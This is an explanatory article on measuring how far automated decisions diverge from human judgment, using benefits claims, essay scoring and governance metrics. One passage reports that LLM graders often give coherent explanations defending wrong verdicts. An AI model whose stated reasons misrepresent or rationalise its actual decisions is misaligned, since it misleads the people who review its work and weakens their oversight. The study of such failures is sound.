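# Measuring the gap between human judgment and automated decisions as a tool of governance

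## What is compared when a machine's decisions are measured against human judgment?

When software takes over decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a benefit or which posts stay online, one way to check it is to have people decide the same cases and see how far the answers differ. The gap is the measured difference between a machine's decisions and a stated human reference on the same cases. Regulators, auditors and engineers want to use it as a tool of governance, so that an institution can judge how far to rely on a machine and when someone has to step in. An unemployment claim shows what goes into this measurement.

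Suppose a woman loses her job six weeks into a thirteen-week quarter. She earned $1,300 a week, so her employer reports $7,800 in wages for the quarter. She claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks and truthfully reports no earnings in them. The benefits agency's software has only the quarterly total. It divides $7,800 by thirteen, assigns her $600 for every week, and flags the claim as fraud because she reported no earnings. A caseworker with the same file calls the employer, learns the date of her last shift, and approves the claim.

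The woman in the example is invented, but Michigan did average wages this way. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency traced 72% of the fraud findings it had reversed to wages averaged over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the state's automated system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and reports a $20 million settlement.

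In the invented case, the caseworker's approval is the reference judgment, the human decision to which the machine's decision is compared. If caseworkers and software both decide the same thousand claims and differ on eighty, the disagreement rate is 8%. An override occurs when a caseworker sees the fraud flag and cancels it. If she decides without having seen the software's output, her decision is a blind judgment.

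### Decisions, reasons and results

A disagreement rate counts how often a machine's decisions differ from a person's. The reasons for the decisions can also differ, and what actually happens can differ from what the person in charge intended. Any two of the three (decisions, reasons and results) can match while the third does not.

If the employer never files its wage report, the software finds no wages to average and approves the claim. The caseworker approves it because she has confirmed the last shift. The decisions match and the woman gets the right money, but the software's reason is worthless because it would approve anyone whose employer was late with the paperwork.

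Or suppose both approve for the caseworker's reason, and the payment system then sends the money to an account the woman has closed. Their decisions and reasons match, but nobody wanted this result. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Sending the money to a closed account is a failure of execution, so comparing decisions would not detect it.

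The caseworker and the software can also differ only in their decisions. The caseworker notices that a quarterly total cannot show which weeks the woman worked, and the software flags the same problem. The caseworker calls the employer and approves the claim. The software refers the file to a supervisor, who also calls the employer and approves the claim that afternoon. The woman gets the same money on the same day, on the same grounds, but the case still counts as a disagreement.

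Differences in reasons are the hardest of these to detect. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether precedent favored upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and had ridiculed the tribunal. When precedent favored upholding and the defendant was unrepentant, all the judges upheld the conviction, as did GPT-4o in 24 of 25 runs. When the precedent was the same but the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, while the judges did so only 40% of the time.

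The model was following precedent, while the judges were responding to the man. Anyone who tested only the unsympathetic version would have found a gap of four percentage points and might well have concluded that the model reasoned like a judge. The experiment had only 31 judges across four versions, its 25 runs were repeats of one model rather than 25 independent deciders, and GPT-4o read summaries of documents that were too long for it. Even so, the 60-point difference is statistically significant.

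Reading the judges' opinions would not have exposed this, because their written reasons never mention sympathy. A machine's written reasons are no more reliable. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that grade other models' answers. When a grader reached the wrong verdict, human readers could recover that verdict from 87% of its explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%, so most of the explanations coherently defended a wrong answer. Evaluators need one test of whether a machine's reasons fit its own decision and another of whether that decision fits the human one.

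### The choices behind a number

The choice of cases can greatly change the measured gap. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state's automated system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a review of some of them found the system wrong 93% of the time. The following May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that its staff had reviewed 14,454 of 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of the cases they reviewed. Each percentage applies only to the cases in that review, so neither can be taken as the error rate for all 53,633.

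The difficulty of the test cases affects measured agreement as much as their selection does. In a content moderation experiment, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and language models each picked one of two offensive posts. The models matched the person's pick 49–60% of the time when both posts used the same slur, and 84–97% of the time when the two slurs were furthest apart in offensiveness. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found something similar when 13 models and three doctoral students classified political texts. In the tasks that people coded more consistently, the models' agreement with one student averaged about 0.89 on texts where the other two students agreed, and 0.66 where those two were split. The same models would therefore score about 0.87 on a test set where nine in ten texts were clear,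 and about 0.78 on an even mix. A vendor free to choose the test cases could get a flattering number without falsifying anything.

The comparison also depends on who supplies the reference judgment. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a decision similar to the benefits claim: which homeless households in St. Louis should get scarce, intensive housing help. On ten pairs of households, the models' choices broadly resembled those of lay people, but their rankings did not resemble the official scores of need. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, ran from −0.20 to 0.22. The official scores in turn predicted caseworkers' actual allocations poorly, with some success only for single adults. "Human judgment" could thus mean the judgment of the public, the scoring rules or the caseworkers, and these did not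 agree with one another. The contrast between the models' agreement with lay people and with the official scores is somewhat hard to interpret, because confidentiality limited the researchers to two small local models for the ranking, and these ordered the same households quite differently from one run to the next.

The reference also includes the instructions people were given. Michigan's reviewers applied a different rule from the one that had produced the fraud findings. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed quarterly averaging, so the agency reversed those findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of the 47.5% therefore reflects the change of rule rather than caseworkers judging the same evidence differently. In one task Nakamura and colleagues studied, clearer instructions raised agreement among the three students from about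 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the students.

Whether people judge without first seeing the machine's answer may matter more than any of this. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 crowd workers to attach themes to excerpts from community conversations. On the main set of 200 excerpts, majorities of workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen them, and with 81–87% when the screen showed them as suggestions. GPT-4's measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted answers and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its labels were the same. Crowd workers doing a subjective task may be easier to sway than experienced caseworkers, but an agency that shows its staff the fraud flag first cannot learn from their agreement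 what they would have decided alone.

Finally, someone has to decide how serious each kind of difference is. A simple disagreement rate counts a false accusation of fraud the same as a $5 payment error. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, measures errors in dollars and excludes small ones. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group that thinks the official error rates are far too low, notes that errors of up to $58 do not count in fiscal 2026. It cites a government analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the cutoff made up 38% of misspent dollars. SNAP adds underpayments to overpayments, so $100 too much for one household and $100 too little for another count as $200 of error. This is sensible accounting, but a family left short of food would probably consider the underpayment worse.

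### From a statistic to a governance metric

SNAP's payment error rate is also a good example of a governance metric. A statistic becomes one when it has a defined set of cases, a named reference, a threshold, someone who must act when the number crosses the threshold, and a consequence.

The US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control* describes a system that compares states' decisions on food benefits with the findings of trained reviewers, who verify each household's circumstances and interview its members. The states together review a sample of about 50,000 cases a year, and the department re-reviews about half of them to check the reviewers. A state with an error rate of 6% or more must write and carry out a corrective action plan. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026). Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) explains that the federal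 government has always paid the full cost of benefits, but that from fiscal 2028 states must pay a share that depends on their error rate. A state with a rate from 6% up to 8% must pay 5% of its benefit costs, and states with higher rates must pay up to 15%.

The SNAP error rate is still imprecise. A state measured at 5.9% would pay nothing and one measured at 6.1% would pay 5%. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* points out that the state samples are so small that chance partly determines what each state pays. The rate also compares the agency's decision, however it was made, with what a reviewer later finds, so it doesn't measure the gap between machine and human. But a disagreement rate for automated claims could replace it in the same system with few changes.

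Michigan's 93% figure was not part of any such system. It came out in December 2016, sixteen months after the agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions, and prompted a congressman to call for a wider review. The people accused of fraud waited nearly nine years for their settlement.

### What people want the number for

Comparing a machine's decisions with a person's can help that person decide what to delegate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a program on algorithms for decisions where experts disagree, such as whom to treat first on a battlefield. According to Turek (2024), the program's goal is an alignment score, which measures how closely an algorithm's choices match one person's decision-making tendencies. The score is meant to support trust in the narrow sense of a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to the algorithm. Similarly, a caseworker might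 let software settle the kinds of claims that it decides as she would.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, propose a different test for content moderation at Reddit, where both work. They would automate only groups of at least 25 decisions in which the written rules can support at least 90% of the decisions and no more than 15% are ambiguous. They object to relying on agreement alone because, in about 80% of the cases their model "missed" according to moderators' labels, its decision was defensible under the rules. In about 6% of cases, the model matched the human label but the rules did not support the decision. Reddit has not deployed the test, which would compare the model's decisions with a language model's judgment of what the rules support instead of with moderators' labels.

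Comparing human and machine decisions can also show whether human review is real. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that 20 of them prohibit or restrict decisions made solely by machine. Most of the evidence Green reviewed suggests that people cannot reliably provide this oversight. Blind judgments, made without seeing the machine's output, can test this in a particular office. If caseworkers who judge blind would reject one fraud flag in five, while colleagues who see the flags cancel one in a hundred, the review is probably catching very little.

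The gap could also be used to tell users when a machine has decided for them. Kadowaki's *Strategic Proposal*, a submission to a European Commission forum, suggests measuring how far the state of affairs an AI system brings about diverges from what the user originally intended. It calls this "State Discrepancy" and adds the principle that users must be able to perceive any delegation of judgment to a machine. Because this measure compares the result with the user's intention, a caseworker's opinion of the same file would not help to calculate it.

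No standard measure of the gap exists for any of these purposes. DARPA acknowledges in its description of the *In the Moment* program that methods to quantify how individual people decide are lacking. Kadowaki calls the point at which a person cedes judgment to a machine largely undefined in practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on monitoring automated risk decisions, finds many governance frameworks but a shortage of measurement methods that work before the true outcomes are known. A benefits agency that wants to measure the gap today has to make all the choices above itself, and its figure will not be comparable with that of an agency that chose differently.

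## How is disagreement turned into a number, and when is it small enough?

Almost every measure of the gap has the same form. Take a situation, work out how far the machine's response is from the human's, and average that distance over all the situations the machine will meet:

gap = Σ P(s) × d(h(s), m(s))

Here s is a situation, such as a benefits claim, and h(s) and m(s) are the human's and the machine's responses to it. The distance between the two responses is d, P(s) is the share of cases like s, and Σ means adding up over all situations.

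Halpern (2021), in *Social choice using moral metrics*, uses the same two ingredients, a distribution of situations and a distance between responses, to measure how far apart two moral systems are. Halpern treats a moral system as a black box that takes in a situation and returns a response, possibly with some randomness. This makes it possible to compare two systems without knowing how either works, so the method can also compare a caseworker with a piece of software. However, the formula ignores reasons, so two deciders who approve the same claim are at distance zero even if one of them has a worthless reason.

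The overall gap depends on how often the software and the caseworkers disagree on each type of claim and how common each type is. Suppose an agency's software disagrees with its caseworkers on 2% of claims from people with one employer and 40% of claims from people with several. If 5% of claims involve several employers, the overall gap is 3.9%. In a resort town where half of claims involve several employers, the gap is 21%, even with the same software and caseworkers.

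The choice of distance can matter just as much. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares language models with 1,282 Norwegians who answered a questionnaire about moral values. Each profile is five averages, one for each "moral foundation", such as care or fairness. The study compares profiles using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a difference less weight if people often differ from one another in that way. A straight-line distance would give a one-point difference the same weight on every foundation.

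Suppose that care and fairness scores each have a standard deviation of one point, and that people who score high on one usually score high on the other (a correlation of 0.8). One model is a point above the average person on both. Another is a point above on care and a point below on fairness. Both are 1.4 points from the average person in a straight line, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 for the first model and 10 for the second, because few people combine high care with low fairness. This is a sensible way to measure how unusual a model would look among Norwegians, but it's not obviously the right way to measure how objectionable its values are, since values that many people share may still be objectionable.

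### Yes-or-no decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest distance is 0 if the human and the machine agree and 1 if they disagree. The average distance is the disagreement rate.

Suppose a caseworker approves 900 of 1,000 claims and rejects the other 100. Machine A rejects 70 of the claims she approved and approves 70 of those she rejected. Machine B rejects 50 of the claims she approved and approves 90 of those she rejected. Each machine disagrees with her on 140 claims, so each has a disagreement rate of 14%.

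Agreeing 86% of the time sounds respectable, but two deciders who approve nearly everything will agree on most claims even if neither of them reads the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the machine and the caseworker would agree if each kept the same approval rate but approved claims at random. Machine A and the caseworker each approve 900 claims. By chance they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Machine B approves 940 claims, which raises chance agreement to 85.2% and lowers kappa to 0.05, so it agrees with the caseworker barely more often than it would by approving the same number of claims at random.

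Like the disagreement rate, kappa gives equal weight to wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals, where "wrongful" means only that the caseworker decided otherwise. Cost-weighted disagreement weights each kind by how serious it is. If a wrongful rejection has a weight of 10 and a wrongful approval a weight of 1, machine A's cost-weighted disagreement is (70 × 10 + 70 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.77 per claim and machine B's is 0.59.

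| | Rejects claims she approves | Approves claims she rejects | Disagreement rate | Kappa | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Machine B | 50 | 90 | 14% | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |

Machine A has the higher kappa, but machine B has the lower cost. Machine B's cost is lower whenever a wrongful rejection costs even slightly more than a wrongful approval, so the result doesn't depend on the factor of ten.

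The last row of the table shows a machine that approves every claim without looking at it. It has the lowest disagreement rate and by far the lowest cost, so at these prices both A and B are worse than no screening. An agency that compared only A and B could easily miss this. Machine A would beat approving everything only if a wrongful approval cost more than 2.3 times as much as a wrongful rejection, and machine B only if a wrongful approval cost more than five times as much.

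Kappa does at least expose the machine that approves everything, which scores zero. But kappa also depends on the share of claims approved. If the caseworker had approved 500 of the 1,000 claims, and a machine had differed from her on 70 approvals and 70 rejections, the disagreement rate would again be 14% but kappa would be 0.72. Agencies with different approval rates therefore can't compare their kappas. A regulator would do better to ask for four counts: claims that both approve, claims that both reject, and the two kinds of disagreement. Anyone can calculate all three measures from those counts, weighting each kind of disagreement as they think right.

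### Scores, amounts and split opinions

On an essay scored from 0 to 6, a disagreement of one point is routine and a disagreement of five is alarming. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by squaring the difference between the two scores:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared differences / squared differences expected by chance)

An essay on which the human and machine scores differ by three points counts as much as nine essays on which they differ by one. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

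For amounts of money, limits of agreement are easier to interpret. To find them, an evaluator subtracts the caseworker's weekly benefit from the machine's on each claim, then goes 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the average difference. If the machine pays $4 more on average and the standard deviation of the differences is $20, the limits are −$35 and +$43. About 95% of the differences will fall between these limits if they roughly follow a bell curve. A correlation would hide some of this, because a machine that paid everyone exactly $50 more than the caseworkers did would still correlate perfectly with them.

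Sometimes the human reference is a spread of answers instead of a single one. Suppose ten caseworkers each set the penalty for the same late report. Five choose no penalty, and five choose four weeks without benefits. Software run ten times on the same case chooses two weeks every time. Its average matches theirs, even though no caseworker chose two weeks.

The Wasserstein distance measures this difference as the smallest average movement that turns one set of answers into the other. Here every answer has to move by two weeks, so the distance is two weeks. If the software had chosen no penalty six times and four weeks four times, only one answer in ten would have to move, by four weeks, and the distance would be 0.4 weeks.

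The Wasserstein distance captures disagreement reliably only if it is computed for each case and then averaged. Computed over a whole caseload, it can miss disagreements about individual claims. Machine A approves 900 claims and rejects 100, as the caseworker does, so the distance between the two overall distributions is zero, even though 70 people lost benefits that she would have given them.

### The thresholds for essay scoring

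None of these statistics comes with a level at which the gap is acceptable, so somebody has to choose one. Educational testing has a widely used set of thresholds for machines that score written answers, and they come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the testing organization ETS, give them as follows:

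- Weighted kappa, or the correlation, between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Weighted kappa between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below weighted kappa between two humans.
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The rationale for the 0.70 threshold is that its square is about a half, so the machine accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores. This convention is based on variance, not on the harm that a wrong score does to a student.

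Limiting how far machine-human agreement may fall below agreement between humans is a better idea, because it accounts for how hard the task is. If two human raters reach 0.85, the machine must score above 0.75. But this rule is lenient when the human raters agree poorly. If they reach only 0.60, a machine at 0.55 passes, and only the floor of 0.70 excludes it.

The limit on average scores would catch a machine that is consistently harsher than people, but not one that is too harsh on some students and too lenient on others, such as Machine A, which would pass perfectly.

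Williamson and colleagues intended agreement to be only one part of the decision. Their framework also calls for evidence on whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks, and how they affect subgroups of students. Casabianca and colleagues observe that, in practice, the decision to use a machine often depends on whether the agreement statistics pass.

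On one test item, the usual statistics looked excellent, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and average human and machine scores only 0.01 standard deviations apart, but the result on another measure was very poor. That measure shows how much better the machine predicts an answer's "true score", the average it would get if a great many people rated it, than someone who gives every answer the same average mark. A perfect machine gets 1. This one got 0.25, which means it removed only a quarter of the error left by giving every answer the average mark.

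Human scores are noisy, which is part of the difficulty. On one item that Casabianca and colleagues studied, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.82. Even a machine that predicted the true score perfectly would correlate at only about 0.91 with a single rater, so some of the measured gap comes from the rater's error rather than the machine's.

Developers can also raise weighted kappa without making the machine any better at telling a good essay from a bad one. If they shift and stretch its scores until the average and spread match those of the human scores, weighted kappa goes up, although the machine still puts the essays in the same order. This adjustment is legitimate where scores have to be on the human scale.

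A more principled way to set a threshold is to start from the consequences of disagreement. Casabianca and colleagues took an English test that helps decide which schoolchildren need language support, deliberately made the machine scoring of one writing item worse, and measured how the final scores changed. That item carried under 5% of the points on the full test and a larger share on shortened versions. They suggest guidelines that depend on the test's length and stakes. The same reasoning applies to benefits decisions. A disagreement rate that is harmless when the software's output is one of twenty things a caseworker considers could be intolerable when that output alone determines the decision.

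Any threshold needs an allowance for sampling error. A machine that disagrees with people on 14 of 100 test claims could have a true disagreement rate from about 9% to 22%, so a sample of that size can't reliably show whether the machine meets a 15% limit.

### Machine scoring in Texas

Texas uses these rules on a large scale for its STAAR school tests. A redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that machine scoring would cut the number of temporary human scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. The engine learned from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds.

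The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how people check automated scoring in the state's reading and writing tests. The scoring engine scores every answer. A human scorer also reads an answer if it belongs to a random sample of about 10%, if the engine has flagged it as unusual, or if the engine's confidence in its score is in the lowest tenth. The human score overrides the engine's. In spring 2024, people set the final score for about 28% of 9.7 million answers.

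Human scorers do not see the engine's score, so their judgments are blind. This matters because the crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment readily went along with labels they had seen. During the testing period, engineers also refit the engine to the new human scores from the random sample and then rescored every answer, so the engine was calibrated to how people scored this year's students.

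Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine, checked it against the limits of 0.10 and 0.15. It also required exact agreement between engine and human to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below exact agreement between two humans. For the total essay score, which combines two readers' marks and has no human-to-human equivalent, Cambium required a weighted kappa of at least 0.70. All 24 questions passed on the random sample. The engine did poorly on the answers it scored with low confidence, which the agency reasonably takes as a sign that the right ones are going to human scorers. The results would be more reassuring if someone other than the engine's operator had produced them, but the design is good.

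Critics of machine scoring also object that nonsense essays can score well. The Texas engine, for example, uses grammar, spelling, sentence variety and text complexity as well as features associated with meaning. A student who knew how such an engine works might write a long, fluent, correctly spelled essay that makes no sense.

Agreement statistics can't refute this objection, because hardly anyone writes fluent nonsense in an ordinary test. If five essays in 10,000 are fluent nonsense and the engine gives all five full marks, exact agreement with human scorers falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, far less than the allowance of 5.25.

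The Texas engine gives zero to essays of fewer than nine words and to essays that mostly copy the passage or the question, and it sends answers full of unfamiliar words to a person. These checks offer some protection, but fluent nonsense in ordinary vocabulary could get past all of them. If the engine was also confident in its score, the essay would have only about a one in ten chance of reaching a human reader through the random sample.

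The published agreement figures cannot show how often this happens. Before calculating them, Cambium removed the answers that human scorers had marked as off topic, indecipherable or not in prose, because it wanted to know how well the engine reproduces ordinary scores. That aim is reasonable, but it excludes the kind of answers that critics worry about. A better test would be to write nonsense on purpose and see what score the engine gives it.

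The system is still in place. According to the Texas Education Agency, at least 25% of answers go to human scorers, and the agency uses their scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period. In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that an annual review had corrected enough scores to raise the ratings of nine campuses and five districts. The corrections were to very short typed answers, such as a number or a word, none of which the automated engine had scored.

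### Could a model replace one of the people?

A fixed cutoff such as 0.70 doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the task. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask the more practical question of whether a language model is at least as good a choice as hiring another person to label the data. Their test needs at least three people who have all labeled the same set of cases, usually 50 to 100.

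Suppose that three caseworkers, Ana, Ben and Cho, and a language model all decide the same 100 claims. The test then goes like this:

1. Set Ana aside. On each claim, count how many of the other two agree with the model and how many agree with Ana.
2. Find the share of claims on which the model matches Ben and Cho at least as well as Ana does, and the share on which Ana matches them at least as well as the model does. A tie counts toward both shares.
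3. Subtract a handicap from Ana's share, because people cost more than models. Then test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
4. Repeat this with Ben set aside and then with Cho, and correct for the fact that three tests give more chances of a fluke than one.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model and Ana tie on 80 of 100 claims, the model does better on 8, and Ana does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%. A handicap of 0.1 lowers Ana's share to 82%, but the model's six-point lead is too small to be significant on 100 claims. A handicap of 0.2 widens the lead to 16 points, and the model wins even though Ana did better.

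The result therefore depends heavily on the handicap. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This makes sense for a researcher with a small budget, since experts are expensive. It is much harder to defend for a public agency, because agencies tend to use experts where mistakes do the most damage, and the test is easiest to pass there. Calderon and colleagues do suggest that in high-stakes fields a model should have to beat more than half of the people, which would help but would not change the handicap.

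The experiments covered ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now well out of date. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method. Results varied a lot within a single task. When judging photographs of skin lesions, every model passed the test for color features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so an overall pass would be of little use to a doctor who needed to know about the borders.

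A model can also pass with a low rate of agreement. GPT-4o passed on a task that involved choosing from 16 categories to say how two words are related, though it matched the majority of crowd workers only 38% of the time. It failed on a task that involved comparing two conversations with chatbots, where it matched the majority of experts 68% of the time and had a larger handicap. A likely reason is that the crowd workers agreed with one another on only 33% of labels, while the experts agreed on 66%. Passing means that the model is about as good as one of the people in the comparison, so if those people are bad at the task, a model can pass and still be bad at it.

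Failing can be just as uninformative, because it may only mean that the sample was small. On the word task, GPT-4o beat half of the crowd workers when Calderon and colleagues used all of the data. When they repeatedly drew three workers and 100 items, it beat an average of only 17%. They found that a model with a handicap of 0.1 typically needs 100 to 150 cases to pass. For comparing models, they recommend using the chance that a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person, which is simpler and does not rise or fall with sample size.

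Few offices have the same three people decide every case. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea for data in which different people have labeled different cases. It draws several human answers for each case, replaces one with the model's, and compares the mixed panel's agreement with the all-human panel's. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement isn't meaningfully worse. About 100 cases are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world setups. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of decision is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

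### When more than one answer is acceptable

Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer. If Ana dissents because she has noticed something that Ben and Cho missed, the test counts her as a worse annotator. There is a problem even with a single expert, who may think two answers are acceptable but have to pick one.

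*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models that grade other models' output. People who check such a grader usually have to choose a single rating for each item, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues would let them choose every rating that could reasonably apply, and call this set of ratings a response set.

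Recording only one choice per person loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 100 caseworkers review a difficult claim, and 60 choose to approve it while 40 choose to reject it. All 40 may think rejection is the only defensible decision, or 30 of them may think approval would also be acceptable. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, but 60% of caseworkers find approval acceptable in the first case and 90% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, single choices reveal the sets of answers people find acceptable only if the instructions tell people what to do whenever more than one answer seems right.

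This can distort the measured gap because a model may break such ties differently from people. If caseworkers usually approve borderline claims and the software usually rejects them, the disagreement rate will be high even if both assess the merits of every claim identically. Software can also make the same decisions as the caseworkers while classing quite different claims as borderline. If the agency later decides to approve all borderline claims, the two will no longer agree.

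Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a grader chosen by its agreement with people's single ratings could perform as much as 31% worse than one chosen using response sets. In their example of toxic comments, the best grader ranked second to last when judged by single ratings.

This evidence has an important weakness, because Guerdan and colleagues had people's single ratings but not their response sets. They had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They took the range of possible values from the models, which they could ask for both a single rating and a response set. Those values varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 on whether a summary was fluent. When the assumed value for people was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best of the measures that use single ratings did nearly as well as response sets. So the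 study provides strong evidence that rankings can flip, but it doesn't show how often they would flip with real people.

The remedies take little enough effort to be worth using anyway. The simplest is to add a "maybe" option and explain exactly when to choose it. Where that isn't possible, people can give response sets for a small part of the data. In the experiments, having both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

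A benefits agency could do this by also asking caseworkers, after each test claim, whether the opposite decision would have been acceptable. This would take them a little longer. But the agency would then know how many of the 140 claims on which machine A disagrees with the caseworker were close calls, and on how many the caseworker found the machine's decision unacceptable.

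## Which measures of the gap have been proposed for governing AI?

Most of the measures that researchers have proposed specifically for governing AI try to compare the basis for an answer, which may be the user's intention or the reasons a responsible person would have acted on. This goes further than an agency asking its caseworkers whether the opposite decision would also have been acceptable, which already goes beyond counting disagreements. All of these measures are still proposals or early experiments.

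### State Discrepancy

According to Kadowaki, an independent researcher, the European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI-assisted from AI-generated content only in qualitative terms, so users can't tell when they have handed judgment over to the AI. In 2026, Kadowaki proposed settling the question with a number, D, that measures State Discrepancy, the distance between the user's intention and the result.

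Posting on Hacker News as daikikadowaki, in *Is AI hijacking your intent?*, Kadowaki summarized the algorithm from a white paper on the open repository Zenodo. It has three thresholds, α, β and γ, and four responses:

- If D is below α, the system only updates less often.
- From α up to β, it warns the user with a visual or tactile signal that grows with D.
- From β up to γ, it intervenes by adjusting the user's input.
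- From γ upward, it runs a "defensive protocol".

The summary gives no values for the thresholds and no formula for D, and the results would depend heavily on the formula. Suppose the woman accused of fraud asks a chatbot to tidy up her appeal letter. If D counts changed words, translating the letter into Spanish produces a large discrepancy, even though its meaning is preserved. Deleting "not" from "I did not work in those weeks" produces a tiny one but turns her appeal into a confession. A formula based on meaning would give the deletion the larger discrepancy.

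The system also has no access to her intention, only to her prompt, which is a short and possibly careless description of what she wants. She may change her mind when she reads the draft, and comparing what she wanted before and after can't show whether she learned something or the system manipulated her.

One commenter asked whether there is an agreed technique for measuring the discrepancy between a prompt and an output, and suggested that inventing one would be a more meaningful contribution. Kadowaki replied that there is no standard yet and "that is precisely the point". On this view, the paper is a normative framework under which users must be able to see the measure, whichever one engineers choose. This is a reasonable defense of Kadowaki's disclosure principle, that delegation must be perceivable. But it doesn't justify using D to separate AI-assisted from AI-generated content, because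 a threshold on an undefined quantity is no more precise than the qualitative language it would replace.

The same thread also revealed a problem with the disclosure principle. Kadowaki had used AI to phrase the comments but said so only when asked, and conceded that this arguably broke the principle. Another commenter replied that the AI's role had been obvious from the start. A rule that delegation must be perceivable would therefore have to specify who must be able to perceive it. State Discrepancy remains one person's untested proposal, and considerably more work has been done on the measures of reasons.

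### Tracking a person's reasons

Campaigners and governments have demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on what it means. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a philosophical account that also covers civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They set two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use.

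Tracking concerns what would happen if things were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis match. Rain stops play in the Wimbledon final, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer won. A viewer who thinks the match is live sees him win and switches off the television. Play then resumes, and Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that he won this year is true, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so she doesn't know that he won.

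A machine can also be right by accident. For example, an image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. If a zoologist labeled a test set with the same pattern, the disagreement rate between the zoologist and the classifier would be close to zero, but the classifier would still mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

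To measure tracking, a tester therefore has to change a reason on purpose and see whether the decision changes with it. Counting disagreements in a sample of ordinary cases can't measure it. The benefits software that approved a claim because the employer had not filed a wage report would seem to decide correctly until a tester supplied the report.

The tester also has to change things that should make no difference. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A car that brakes for billboards as well as pedestrians is tracking something other than pedestrian safety.

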